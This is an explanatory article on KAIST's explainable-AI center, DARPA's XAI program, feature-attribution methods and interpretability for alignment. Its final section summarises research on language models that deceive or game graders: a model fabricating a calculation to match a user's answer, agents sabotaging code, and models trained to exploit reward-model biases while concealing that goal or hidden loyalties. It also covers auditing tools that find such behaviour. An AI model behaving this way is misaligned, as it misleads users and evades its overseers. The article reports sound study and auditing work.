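# KAIST's Explainable AI Center, DARPA's XAI Program and Interpretability for AI Alignment

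## How the center took up DARPA's goal of explaining AI to its users

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is research on AI systems that can give people understandable reasons for their outputs. The KAIST Explainable Artificial Intelligence Center ("the center") is a South Korean research group that the computer scientist Jaesik Choi has directed since it began in 2017. It started at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST) and moved in 2019 to KAIST, one of the country's main science and engineering universities. The Korean government funds its largest projects. The center states its goal in nearly the same words that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, used for the goal of its own Explainable Artificial Intelligence program ("the DARPA program"), which ran from 2017 to 2021.

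A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Nobody chooses the individual numbers it multiplies by, of which there are often billions. An automatic training procedure adjusts them slightly after each batch of examples so that the outputs improve. The finished network contains no list of rules to read. Nearly all the numbers can contribute to a single output, and each can also affect thousands of unrelated outputs. AI programs of earlier decades used explicit logic, so a programmer could print out the steps that led to a conclusion. Even those printouts fell short of what users needed, as Gunning and Aha recount in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, and the programs broke down on real-world problems. The learned models that replaced them perform far better but don't provide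 a readable record of their steps.

There are two different reasons to want an explanation anyway. Suppose a bank's model advises against a loan. The loan officer who must decide whether to follow that advice is an end user, someone who relies on the system but did not build it. The explanation succeeds if the officer follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, which XAI researchers call appropriate trust.

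The other reason to explain a model is to check what it has learned. The bank's model might rely on a proxy for the applicant's neighborhood and still give sensible answers in every case that anyone thought to test. Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, worry about a more serious case, in which a model has goals that its outputs do not reveal. An explanation used for checking has to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes, but a loan officer doesn't need to be able to follow it. Users can be reassured by a smooth explanation that is false, and a doctor between appointments can't use a true one that covers ten thousand internal parts. The DARPA program and the center both started from the first reason.

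### The DARPA program

DARPA called for proposals in August 2016. David Gunning, who managed the program, presented the call to prospective bidders on August 11. His slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), center the plan on the user. They show a person facing an AI system and wondering why it did one thing and not another, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it, and how to correct it. The program was meant to produce systems that would enable that person to answer all of these questions.

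Gunning defined the target audience as end users who depend on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions. Gunning and Aha give two military examples. An intelligence analyst who gets a recommendation from a data-analysis system needs to know why it flagged an activity for further investigation. An operator who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route needs to understand how it makes decisions so that they can use it properly on the next mission. DARPA's definition of explainable AI therefore required a system to explain single decisions and also to convey its strengths and weaknesses and how it would behave in future. The requirement about future behavior comes close to checking what a model has learned, but DARPA set it to help operators plan missions.

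DARPA planned the program on the assumption that there is a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. In Gunning's chart of learning methods, deep learning (neural networks with many layers) ranked highest for accuracy and lowest for explainability, while decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, ranked the opposite way. Gunning labeled the chart "notional", and it was not based on measurements. DARPA still concluded from it that the program should seek a portfolio of methods rather than a single best one, so that future developers could choose a method depending on whether they needed more accuracy or more explanation.

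Gunning and Aha describe three strategies for filling that portfolio:

- Deep explanation kept the neural network and modified it. A team could change the training data, the layers or the training objective so that the network learned features that people can recognize. It could also train a second network to put the first one's decisions into words, much as captioning software describes photographs.
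- Interpretable models started from methods with a structure that people can read, such as lists of if-then rules or models of cause and effect, and tried to make them perform better.
- Model induction took any finished model as a black box, fed it varied inputs, watched the outputs and inferred a simpler model that behaved approximately the same way.

At least two of these methods have a problem with faithfulness. Gunning and Aha note that the second, captioning network would generate explanations without explicitly identifying the features that the first network used. Model induction, by design, produces only an approximation of the original model. Both methods could still help an analyst sort good recommendations from false alarms, but the problem matters more to someone who wants to know what the original network learned.

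DARPA expected to fund eight to twelve developer teams and picked eleven. Each team had to deliver both an explainable model and an interface that presented the explanations, so each had to pair machine-learning researchers with specialists in human-computer interaction. Five teams worked on data analytics, where an analyst looks for items of interest in large amounts of video, images and text. Three worked on autonomy, where an operator directs a system such as a drone, and three worked on both. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, including what makes a person satisfied with an explanation of how a complex system works and how to measure the explanation's quality.

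The Naval Research Laboratory served as the government's independent evaluator. Gunning and Aha argued that nobody could score explanations automatically, and that only experiments with people would show whether an explanation improved understanding, performance and trust. The laboratory's independence was limited because, in the first phase, the developers ran the experiments on their own systems and chose their own test problems. The laboratory supplied the framework for those experiments, with the psychology team's help.

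Work began in May 2017. The first phase was to last 18 months and the second 30. In the second phase, Gunning planned to give all the developers common test problems defined by the evaluator. The final deliverable would be a software library for building explainable systems, open to defense or commercial use, according to DARPA's program web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

### The center's founding, move and money

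The Korean project began in July 2017, two months after the American one, but had separate origins. Artificial intelligence was one of nine national research projects considered at a government strategy meeting in 2016, alongside self-driving cars, precision medicine and fine dust. The Ministry of Science and ICT chose UNIST to lead part of the AI project. Choi's partners were KAIST, Korea University, the Severance Hospital of Yonsei University and the company AItrics, according to *UNIST Embarks on Developing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a UNIST release in R&D World. They hoped to bring AI into clinical diagnosis and financial trading, where people were reluctant to rely on systems that could not explain their decisions. The city of Ulsan, which had worked with UNIST since the planning stage, hoped that better forecasts of raw-material prices would help local firms such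 as Hyundai Heavy Industries and SK Energy. The center held its opening ceremony on September 25 (UNIST, 2017).

Choi joined KAIST in September 2019, and the center moved there too. The move was complete by January 2020, according to a workshop notice from Choi's research group, the KAIST Statistical Artificial Intelligence Lab. By then the lab counted about 250 researchers in the project, at KAIST, Korea University, Seoul National University, Yonsei, UNIST and AItrics. The first period of government funding ran to December 2021. The second began in April 2022, with an end date of December 2026.

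The published funding figures look inconsistent, mostly because they cover different things. For the first period, according to the UNIST release, the government was to provide 15 billion won for up to five years. Korea Biomedical Review reported the same sum, converting it to $13.7 million. Ulsan promised another 400 million won over four years. Choi (2025), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists 15.4 billion won for July 2017 to December 2021, which equals the two contributions combined, although Choi credits the whole amount to the ministry's funding agency.

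UNIST's report of the opening ceremony gave a figure of 1.5 billion won, next to Ulsan's 400 million. UNIST had announced ten times as much a month earlier, so the lower figure could be a misplaced decimal point. It could also be the first installment, since 15 billion won spread evenly over four and a half years comes to about 1.7 billion for the first six months. Either way, it is not the size of the project. The 170 billion won mentioned in the same report was the planned investment in the whole national AI project up to 2023, not in this project alone.

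The center's grant for the second period is 13 billion won over 57 months. KAIST announced it as funding for a "plug and play" platform, software that chooses explanation methods and applies them to models built by others. A slide on the second period in Choi's conference talk *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a much larger figure, 45 billion won, as the Korean government's investment in XAI. The government's strategy for trustworthy AI, *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략* (2021), lists the same sum as the planned national budget for explainability research from 2022 to 2026. The center's 13 billion won, a little under a third of that budget, very likely comes from it, because the strategy calls for technology that adds explanations to existing systems, as the center's platform does.

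### How far DARPA was the template

The best evidence that the center took up DARPA's goal is *Welcome to XAIC*, the greeting from its director, Choi, on the center's website. Here is the greeting beside the program's goal as Gunning and Aha state it.

| DARPA program | The center |
|---|---|
| "create a suite of new or modified ML techniques" | "create a suite of new or modified machine learning techniques" |
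| "that produce explainable models" | identical |
| "when combined with effective explanation techniques" | identical |
| "enable end users to understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" | "enable and users to understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" |
| AI systems of the "emerging generation" | identical, with "Artificial Intelligence" written out |

The only differences are that two abbreviations are spelled out and "end users" has become "and users", which makes no sense in the sentence and looks like a copying error. The center clearly copied DARPA, since Gunning told bidders about users who would "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems in August 2016, eleven months before the center existed.

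It is unclear from the greeting when the center adopted the goal. Choi signs it as director of the KAIST center, so its present form dates from 2019 at the earliest. In 2017 Choi described the project as an effort to develop AI systems that explain how they reach decisions from real-world data, and did not mention trust or managing AI. The KAIST Explainable Artificial Intelligence Center's *Introduction*, a general description of the center, seems to combine DARPA's wording with Choi's. It has DARPA's "new or modified machine learning techniques" in one sentence and Choi's "real-world data" in the next.

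The personal contacts are well documented, and they also came after the founding. In October 2018 Choi was a program chair of a symposium in Seoul sponsored by the Korean ministry, and Asia Research News (2018) announced Gunning as a keynote speaker. In February 2019 Choi gave a talk on Korean XAI research at a meeting of the DARPA program's lead researchers in Berkeley. Later that year Gunning, Choi and four others published a short article, *XAI – Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, in the journal Science Robotics. In a 2020 talk Choi showed the chart of performance against explainability, citing that article, and a slide on DARPA's view of AI history as three "waves". Choi's 2022 talk, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Connect AI and Human*, also included the waves.

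The center had influences besides DARPA. The other keynote speaker in Seoul was Klaus-Robert Müller of the Berlin Big Data Center, with which KAIST's center also had regular exchanges. In the 2022 talk, Choi cited a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car and European data-protection law as reasons for explainable AI before getting to DARPA.

There is less evidence that DARPA influenced the center's founding. UNIST did not mention DARPA in its announcements of August and September 2017. Choi's laboratory, which then called itself SAIL@UNIST, thanked "oversea collaborators" without naming them. The timing is consistent with borrowing from DARPA. So is the word "explainable", which the Korean project used from the start and which DARPA had deliberately chosen over "interpretable" or "transparent". Choi probably had the American program in mind when applying. But this inference rests on wording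 and contacts, and neither the ministry nor the center is known to have said that it decided to follow DARPA.

### What the center did not copy

DARPA paid eleven teams to try different approaches in parallel and planned to compare them on common problems, while Korea funded one consortium under one director. Money may be part of the reason. At the $800,000 to $2 million per team per year that Gunning quoted to bidders, eleven teams would cost about $35 million to $88 million over four years, several times the Korean budget for the first period.

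The consortium also had no separate psychology team. Its partners contributed machine learning, patient data and knowledge of finance, but no one had the task of working out what makes an explanation good for the person who receives it. This is a large omission for a group with DARPA's goal, because whether users "appropriately trust" an AI system is a question about human behavior, and DARPA had set up a team to define and measure such behavior.

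The center chose civilian settings, hospitals and banks, whereas DARPA wrote of "future warfighters" and their machine partners. In 2017 UNIST did name military operations among the fields that unexplained AI was holding back. Choi also lists a share of 250 million won in a project for South Korea's Agency for Defense Development in 2023 and 2024, but that is very small next to the center's two main grants.

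It is less clear whether the Korean program had an independent evaluator. In the 2022 talk, Choi showed a diagram of the first period with the ministry at the top and, below it, boxes labeled "Evaluator" and "Explainable Learning Systems", both DARPA's terms. The slide's text doesn't name the evaluator, and Choi's talks and the center's notices show no sign of an outside body that ran experiments on users, as the Naval Research Laboratory's framework required of the American teams. According to the next slide, the partners that supplied the medical and financial data were also to "evaluate usability", and the plan included entries in international competitions in trading and medical data. Such competitions would mostly reward accurate predictions. A hospital that tries out a system it helped build can tell the developers a good deal about whether doctors find it usable, but as a member of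 the project it has a stake in the answer.

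## How explanations for users are made and tested

The center explains models to their users mainly through input attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to one output. The scores form a heatmap over the pixels or patches of a photograph, or a ranked list of facts about a loan applicant. A bank or hospital can get these scores for a model it already owns without retraining it.

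### Dividing an output among the inputs

Many attribution methods are based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a fair way to split what a group of players earns together. Each player's share is the average of what that player adds to every possible group of the others. In machine learning, the players are the input features, and the total to divide is the model's output.

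Suppose a bank's model rates an applicant's risk of default from two facts, missed payments and high debt. When a fact is withheld, a neutral value replaces it. The model outputs 0 with neither fact, 0.6 with either fact alone and 0.8 with both. If missed payments come first, they add 0.6 and high debt then adds 0.2. In the opposite order, these amounts are swapped. Each fact's average over the two orders is 0.4, which is its Shapley value. The two values sum to 0.8, the model's full output, a property game theorists call efficiency.

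The two facts overlap, so their joint effect is 0.4 smaller than the sum of their separate effects. This difference is their interaction (0.8 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0 = −0.4). *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games* (Chang, Lee and Choi, 2025) proves that a feature's Shapley value equals what the feature adds on its own plus a weighted sum of its interactions with the other features. With two features the weight is one half, so each fact scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, as before.

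Chang and colleagues think this subtraction often misleads people about neural networks. Their example is a function that adds the largest of 1, 1, 1 and 4 to the largest of 6, 6, 6 and 7, so the output is 4 + 7 = 11. The Shapley value of the 4 is 3.25 and that of the 7 is 2.5, although most people would expect the 7 to get more credit. The 7 gets less because any of the 6s could nearly replace it, while nothing comes close to replacing the 4. Image networks contain many steps of this kind, in which only the largest of several neighboring values passes to the next layer.

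Their alternative, Aggregated Positive Interactions, counts every negative interaction as zero and keeps the positive ones. The 7 then gets 7 and the 4 gets 4. Each fact in the bank example gets 0.6.

This method gives up efficiency, so the bank's two scores now sum to 1.2 for an output of 0.8. In the example with the maximums, the other six features also get their own full values, so the eight scores total 32 for an output of 11. Chang and colleagues accept this because, they argue, a fixed total forces down the scores of overlapping features. But a loan officer can no longer read a score as a share of the result, or tell from 0.6 and 0.6 whether the two facts are separate problems or largely the same one. This matters to the applicant, because paying off the debt would lower the output only from 0.8 to 0.6. So 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 are all defensible scores for high debt, depending on whether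 the officer wants to know its effect alone, on average, or on top of the missed payments.

Chang and colleagues also warn against dropping all negative interactions in problems such as regression, where the model predicts a quantity and a fall in the output is itself meaningful. The warning could apply to much of the center's work in finance, including the raw-material price forecasts that Ulsan wanted.

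They tested the new rule on image classifiers, without human participants. In one test, they cut each picture into 400 patches and restored the patches in order of score until the model's output almost matched the original. This took an average of 203 patches with the new rule, compared with 282 with sampled Shapley values, 272 with KernelSHAP, a popular approximation to Shapley values, and 343 with integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a blank image to the real one. The new scores seem to pick out a smaller set of patches that is enough for the decision. In a different test, which used only the top or bottom 30% of patches, KernelSHAP sometimes did better.

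*Relative Attributing Propagation* (Nam, Gur and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier method that Choi developed with researchers at Korea University and Tel Aviv University. The method passes the output's score backward through the network, layer by layer, and separates the relevant regions of an image from the irrelevant ones while keeping the total score fixed.

No experiment can settle which of these rules is right, because they answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions that users rarely see, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. In the bank example, somebody had to pick the neutral values. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A doctor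 who switched methods could easily get a different list of reasons for the same diagnosis.

### Plug and Play XAI

The center's response to this abundance of methods is software that chooses among them. KAIST released the Plug and Play XAI framework as open source under the Apache 2.0 license. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *PnPXAI*, describe how it works:

1. A detector traces the operations in the user's model and identifies the types of layer it contains.
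2. A recommender looks up those layers and the type of data in a table, and keeps the explanation methods that suit both. For one common image network that answers questions about pictures, it keeps nine.
3. An explainer runs the remaining methods. The pool includes KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and Relative Attributing Propagation.
4. An evaluator scores the explanations with automatic measures, and an optimizer tries out different settings for each method and keeps the ones that score best.
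5. The framework ranks the explanations and displays them with their scores. Users can decide how much each measure counts toward the ranking, according to Choi.

The automatic measures cover correctness, continuity and compactness. A common test of correctness, also called faithfulness, is to delete the inputs with the highest scores and see how far the model's performance falls. Continuity means that similar inputs get similar explanations, and compactness means that the explanation is short.

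Kim and colleagues took these from a published list of twelve properties and left out any that require human judgment, because people's opinions of a heatmap can be a poor guide to what the model attends to. This is a good reason when testing faithfulness, since a heatmap that highlights a tumor looks convincing whether or not the model used the tumor. But the measures are imperfect even for faithfulness. A picture with patches deleted may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. The measures also don't test whether an explanation helps the reader. A doctor could misunderstand an explanation that is correct, stable and short, or have no use for it.

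The framework's medical demonstrations show how easy it is to confuse the two questions. In one, Kim and colleagues trained a network to detect liver tumors in CT scans and checked whether the heatmaps fell in the right place. Tuning the settings improved most methods' results on this check. But they counted both the tumor and the healthy liver as correct, because the network might have used the liver's shape. A heatmap covering the whole liver would therefore pass without helping a radiologist find the tumor.

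In the other, they explained a model that uses 79 features to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in intensive-care patients. The highest-scoring features largely matched the blood markers that doctors already use, and Kim and colleagues took this as confirmation that the model was working correctly. The match is reassuring about the model, but it is a weaker test of the explanations, because a faithful explanation of a bad model should disagree with medical textbooks.

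Kim and colleagues surveyed 31 machine-learning developers and researchers, not end users, from five graduate research groups and one AI company. Their average satisfaction with the framework's four main features ranged from 3.94 to 4.13 out of 5. The survey also covered explanation tools in general. Of the 27 people who had used such tools, 70% said the explanations were hard to trust, 52% that they were hard to understand, and 48% that the methods were hard to find and apply. Plug and Play XAI deals most directly with the difficulty of finding and applying methods, which was the least common of these complaints.

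### DARPA's experiments with people

Gunning and Aha list four conditions for the user experiments in the first phase of the DARPA program. Participants did a task either with an explainable system that gave full, partial or no explanations, or with a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations.

The model is the same with explanations on and off, so any difference between those two conditions comes from the explanations. The partial version helps identify which component made the difference. The unexplainable system is included because making a model explainable could make it less accurate, and users might then do better with an ordinary model and no explanations.

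Besides satisfaction, teams using the framework could measure participants' task performance and whether their trust was appropriate. They could also test a participant's mental model, meaning their understanding of how the system works, for example by asking what the system would do next.

About 12,700 people took part over the course of the program, according to Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a DARPA presentation. Researchers supervised some 1,900 of them, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked through the experiments alone, for instance on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Turek draws these lessons:

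- Users preferred systems that explained their decisions.
- Explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need the help.
- Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and they were particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse.
- Letting users give the system advice increased their trust significantly more than explanations did on their own. At the University of California, Berkeley, researchers had a self-driving system take advice in the form of written rules.

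The finding about wrong answers is the most encouraging for appropriate trust, because users need to overrule the system when it is wrong. The preference for explanations matters much less, since people may also like false ones. Greater trust after giving advice is good only if the system deserves it, and Turek reports that the advice also made the cars safer. Turek presents all of these findings as brief takeaways, without saying how large the effects were. The 12,700 participants were also spread over many different experiments, so the total is weak evidence that any one finding is reliable.

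In one of Turek's examples, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a tool that explained an algorithm's judgments about collapsed lungs by showing radiologists similar images. The radiologists predicted the algorithm's answers better than they identified the condition, which suggests that they had learned something about the algorithm and weren't just giving their own diagnosis. In another, Carnegie Mellon University researchers made a tool for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker has trained into a model to make it answer wrongly. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detectors did alone.

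In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues on Oregon State University's DARPA-funded team had 124 people watch an AI agent play a simple strategy game. They excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which of four targets the agent would attack and then saw what it did. One group got no explanation. Another got saliency maps, which are heatmaps showing which objects most affected the agent's estimates. A third got bars showing the agent's estimate of the points it would gain or lose in each of six categories, such as damage to enemy forts. The last group got both the maps and the bars.

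The bars are faithful by construction because they show the numbers the agent used. It learned a separate estimate for each category, added them up and chose the action with the highest total. Even so, when participants described at the end how the agent made decisions, only the group with both kinds of explanation did significantly better than the group with none (p = 0.005). Results were weaker when participants predicted the agent's actions. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group showed signs of improving over the session. The explanations therefore largely failed to convey how the agent would behave in future, which DARPA wanted them to do.

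What participants noticed depended on which explanations they saw. The agent wrongly expected heavy penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking enemies. Eight participants spotted this flaw, and all eight had seen the bars. But roughly half of the 124 participants had seen the bars, so most of those who saw them missed the flaw. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen the saliency maps.

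The same team got a larger effect by changing what users did with the explanations. In *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues adapted the US Army's after-action review, in which soldiers go over what they expected to happen, what happened and why. They asked experienced players of strategy games to find ten flaws in an agent's reasoning. Everyone had the same explanations, but only some had the review questions. Those with the questions filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, against 6.3 for the others. They also found more of the real flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. Dodge and colleagues concluded that using an explanation is a form of learning, which needs a method as well as material. If they are right, users still need a method for working with a heatmap even when the best one is chosen for them automatically.

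### What the center has tested with doctors and forecasters

The center's kidney-injury project with Seoul National University Bundang Hospital involves clinicians. Its model predicts whether a patient will develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours and gives reasons. Choi compared its predictions with those of eleven people. In the table, recall is the share of actual cases that the model or person predicted, and precision is the share of predicted cases that were real.

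| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 71% | 38% |
| 4 physicians | 77% | 28% |
| 5 medical students | 60% | 33% |
| 2 specialists | 32% | 47% |

The model has the best balance of the two. Their harmonic mean, a standard way to combine them, is about 0.50 for the model and between 0.38 and 0.43 for the human groups. Two specialists are too few to represent their profession, and their low recall may only mean they were cautious about raising an alarm.

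This contest tests only prediction. To find out whether the explanations help, the center would have to give clinicians the model's alarms with and without explanations and compare their decisions. This would probably be worth doing, because at 38% precision more than six in ten alarms are false, so much of the system's value depends on whether doctors can tell which ones to believe.

Choi seems to think that ordinary attributions are not enough for doctors. The project also includes what Choi calls "meta-explanation", which gives a reason for each item in the ranking. For example, it might say that creatinine, a waste product in the blood, matters because its level is abnormal. This is a sensible idea, and the same kind of experiment could test it.

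The center's work with weather forecasters comes closer to DARPA's approach. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, started by asking what explanations forecasters wanted. Over a year they met online sixteen times with South Korea's National Institute of Meteorological Sciences and consulted outside experts three times. The institute had built a model that predicts rain one to six hours ahead from radar images. The forecasters wanted to know how well the model does in different types of rain, why it predicts that a rain cloud will grow or fade, and how much confidence it assigns to a given prediction.

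Only the question about reasons required input attribution. For the types of rain, the team trained a classifier to sort the weather into categories that forecasters already use, then charted the model's performance in each. For the question about confidence, they corrected the model's overconfidence. In forecasts six hours ahead, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.32 to 0.003, but at four hours it was still 0.17.

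The heatmaps were harder to interpret. In one storm over the mountains, they matched the meteorology well. In a monsoon case, they highlighted the edge of the radar's range, probably because the rain was moving in from beyond it, and the team regarded this as an artifact. The most practical result came from averaging heatmaps over 75 cases, which indicated that the model uses radar data from within about 150 kilometers of each point. Weather moving at 60 kilometers an hour covers that distance in two and a half hours, so predictions for three or more hours ahead may be guesses. Forecasters could use that limit to decide when to doubt the model.

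Kim and colleagues report that the explanations made the system more useful for decisions and increased users' trust. They also found that users preferred intuitive explanations to those produced by XAI algorithms, even in examples that should have been easy to recognize. This is awkward for the center, whose main software is a collection of such algorithms. The increase in trust is hard to judge on its own, because forecasters need to trust the model less when its predictions are unreliable.

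*Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (2025) describes another interface for forecasters, which searches past radar data for cases similar to the current one. The interface was ready to deploy on the Korea Meteorological Administration's internal network. Forecasting would suit an experiment with DARPA's four conditions, because researchers would know within six hours whether it had rained and could then check whether forecasters had trusted the model in the right cases.

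## How alignment research inspects models, and where the center's work meets it

South Korea's forecasters can compare their model's predictions with the rain that falls a few hours later. Alignment researchers worry about models that could pass every check of that kind and still have learned the wrong goal. Because training adjusts a model according to its outputs, a model with the intended goal may get the same scores as one that has learned to produce whatever its graders reward, and the two may behave differently only when nobody is grading them. A user's satisfaction with a model's explanation doesn't show which of the two it is.

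### How urgent the problem is

Looking back in 2021, the DARPA program's managers and evaluator wrote that the "AI apocalypse has faded from an imminent danger to a distant curiosity". They remembered animated speculation about superintelligence in the press in 2015, when DARPA was drawing up the program, and thought people had since reached a more accurate view of what deep learning could do.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, took nearly the opposite view in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argued that developers can't rule out harmful behavior in systems whose workings they don't understand, and that training could produce a tendency to deceive people without anyone intending it. Questioning a model provides poor evidence, because a deceptive model would give deceptive answers. Amodei compared it to asking people whether they are terrorists. But he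 conceded that nobody had solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in truly real-world conditions, and he sympathized with people who found the theoretical arguments unconvincing.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as autonomous agents. These cases add to the evidence that models can behave badly, but they support inspecting models' internals only indirectly, because anyone watching the models' actions could in principle have caught the failures.

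*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example that supports this more directly. The researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model can't calculate that cosine directly, but the prompt mentioned that the user had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The model wrote out a calculation in which the cosine was 0.8 and the answer was 4. Inside the model, the researchers found that it had got the 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5. When they changed the suggested answer, the written calculation changed to match. A user would have seen an orderly but false explanation that agreed with their own work.

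### Tracing a computation in a language model

To find this out, Lindsey and colleagues needed parts of the model they could name. Single neurons, the network's basic computing units, are mostly unsuitable because each responds to many unrelated things. Researchers think this happens because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out a network's computation from its internal parts, therefore often start with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the model's internal activity as a few active "features" at a time. People can name many of these features. Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

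Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns to reproduce what a layer of neurons computes, not just the activity at one point, so researchers can trace how one feature affects the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains its training, which penalizes both reproduction errors and the use of too many features. About a hundred features are active for each word or piece of a word.

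Replacing the neurons with these features gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. In a small test model with 18 layers, the best replacement predicted the same next word as the original on only 50% of prompts, though the researchers had excluded the easy ones. To study a particular prompt, they add a correction for every remaining error and hold fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another. The outputs then match exactly, but nobody can interpret the corrections, and the replacement may still reach the output by different steps than the original.

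The next step is to draw an attribution graph, in which arrows connect the features active on that prompt. The strength of an arrow is the activity of the feature it starts from, multiplied by the weight of the connection:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

If a feature for Texas has an activity of 2 and its connection to a feature for saying "Austin" has a weight of 0.5, the arrow between them has a strength of 1. The strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Input attribution breaks down a model's output in the same way, but here the method is also applied to each step inside the model. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers typically remove about 90% of the features and corrections, which loses about 20% of the behavior explained. They then group similar features by hand.

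Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin", so the model seems to reason in two steps and use a shortcut at the same time.

All of this describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence of faithfulness because the model gave the specific wrong answer the researchers had predicted.

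The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. It also can't explain why the model attends to one word and not another. In the cosine example, the researchers could show how the model used the suggested answer but not why it attended to that answer.

### Searching for a planted objective

In a harder test, researchers must find a goal they don't already know about. Anthropic set one up in 2025. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model on fictional documents about biases in reward models, the automated graders used in training. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and penalized it for mentioning them. The model also exploited biases it hadn't been trained to exploit, such as a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. It had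 apparently learned a general goal of pleasing the grader, which it kept secret when asked.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights (its internal numbers) and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read the replies, and it failed despite extensive efforts, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. Interpretability may not explain the difference, because the successful teams also had the training data, which included material about the biases. Amodei says only that some of the teams used interpretability tools productively, and four teams are too few to separate the effect of interpretability from that of the data.

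Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model's internals. One feature, representing the biases described in the fictional documents, was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same 100 messages when they presented them outside the conversation format. The model therefore seems to represent the biases whenever it acts as an assistant, even when the topic is unrelated. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. The researchers already knew the model's objective, so they confirmed and located it but did not discover it.

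AI systems now do some of this searching. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken and colleagues (2025) gave the same challenge to an AI investigator that could chat with the model, analyze data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden goal 42% of the time. In one example, it used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. Anthropic has used these agents to help audit its frontier models, starting with Claude 4.

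Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 56 language models in a benchmark called AuditBench. Each model has an implanted behavior that it doesn't disclose when asked, such as a hidden loyalty or opposition to AI regulation. Interpretability tools sometimes helped the AI investigator, but it did best with black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations of the behavior. Anthropic's original model was trained on fictional documents about the biases, so it may have been relatively easy to audit, and a goal that a model picked up by accident would come with no such documents.

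### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had published its own doubts about sparse autoencoders in March 2025. The team had tested ways to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts not seen in training. Detectors based on sparse autoencoder features did worse than linear probes, which are weighted sums of the model's raw activity and took far fewer resources to build. The team cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as one tool among several. In December 2025 it announced that it was moving away from complete reverse engineering toward what it called pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers start from a concrete safety problem and judge a method by whether it helps solve it.

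One reply is that the test favored probes, which need labeled examples of what they are meant to detect. An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such examples, though features could still help the auditor decide what to look for, as in the bottled-water case. AuditBench is the fairer comparison because its investigator does not know the answer in advance, but tools that inspect a model's internals came second there too. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. On the evidence of March 2026, that goal was still some way off, and interpretability looked more like a useful supplement to behavioral testing than a replacement for it.

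### The center's circuits

The center has its own line of research on internal parts, mostly in image models. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, look for circuits, which in their work are sets of connected neurons across several layers that together respond to one visual concept. The center's plug-and-play grant helped to pay for it. The method starts from one image:

1. Find the neurons that respond to this image unusually strongly, in the top 1% across all images. Each is the starting point of a circuit.
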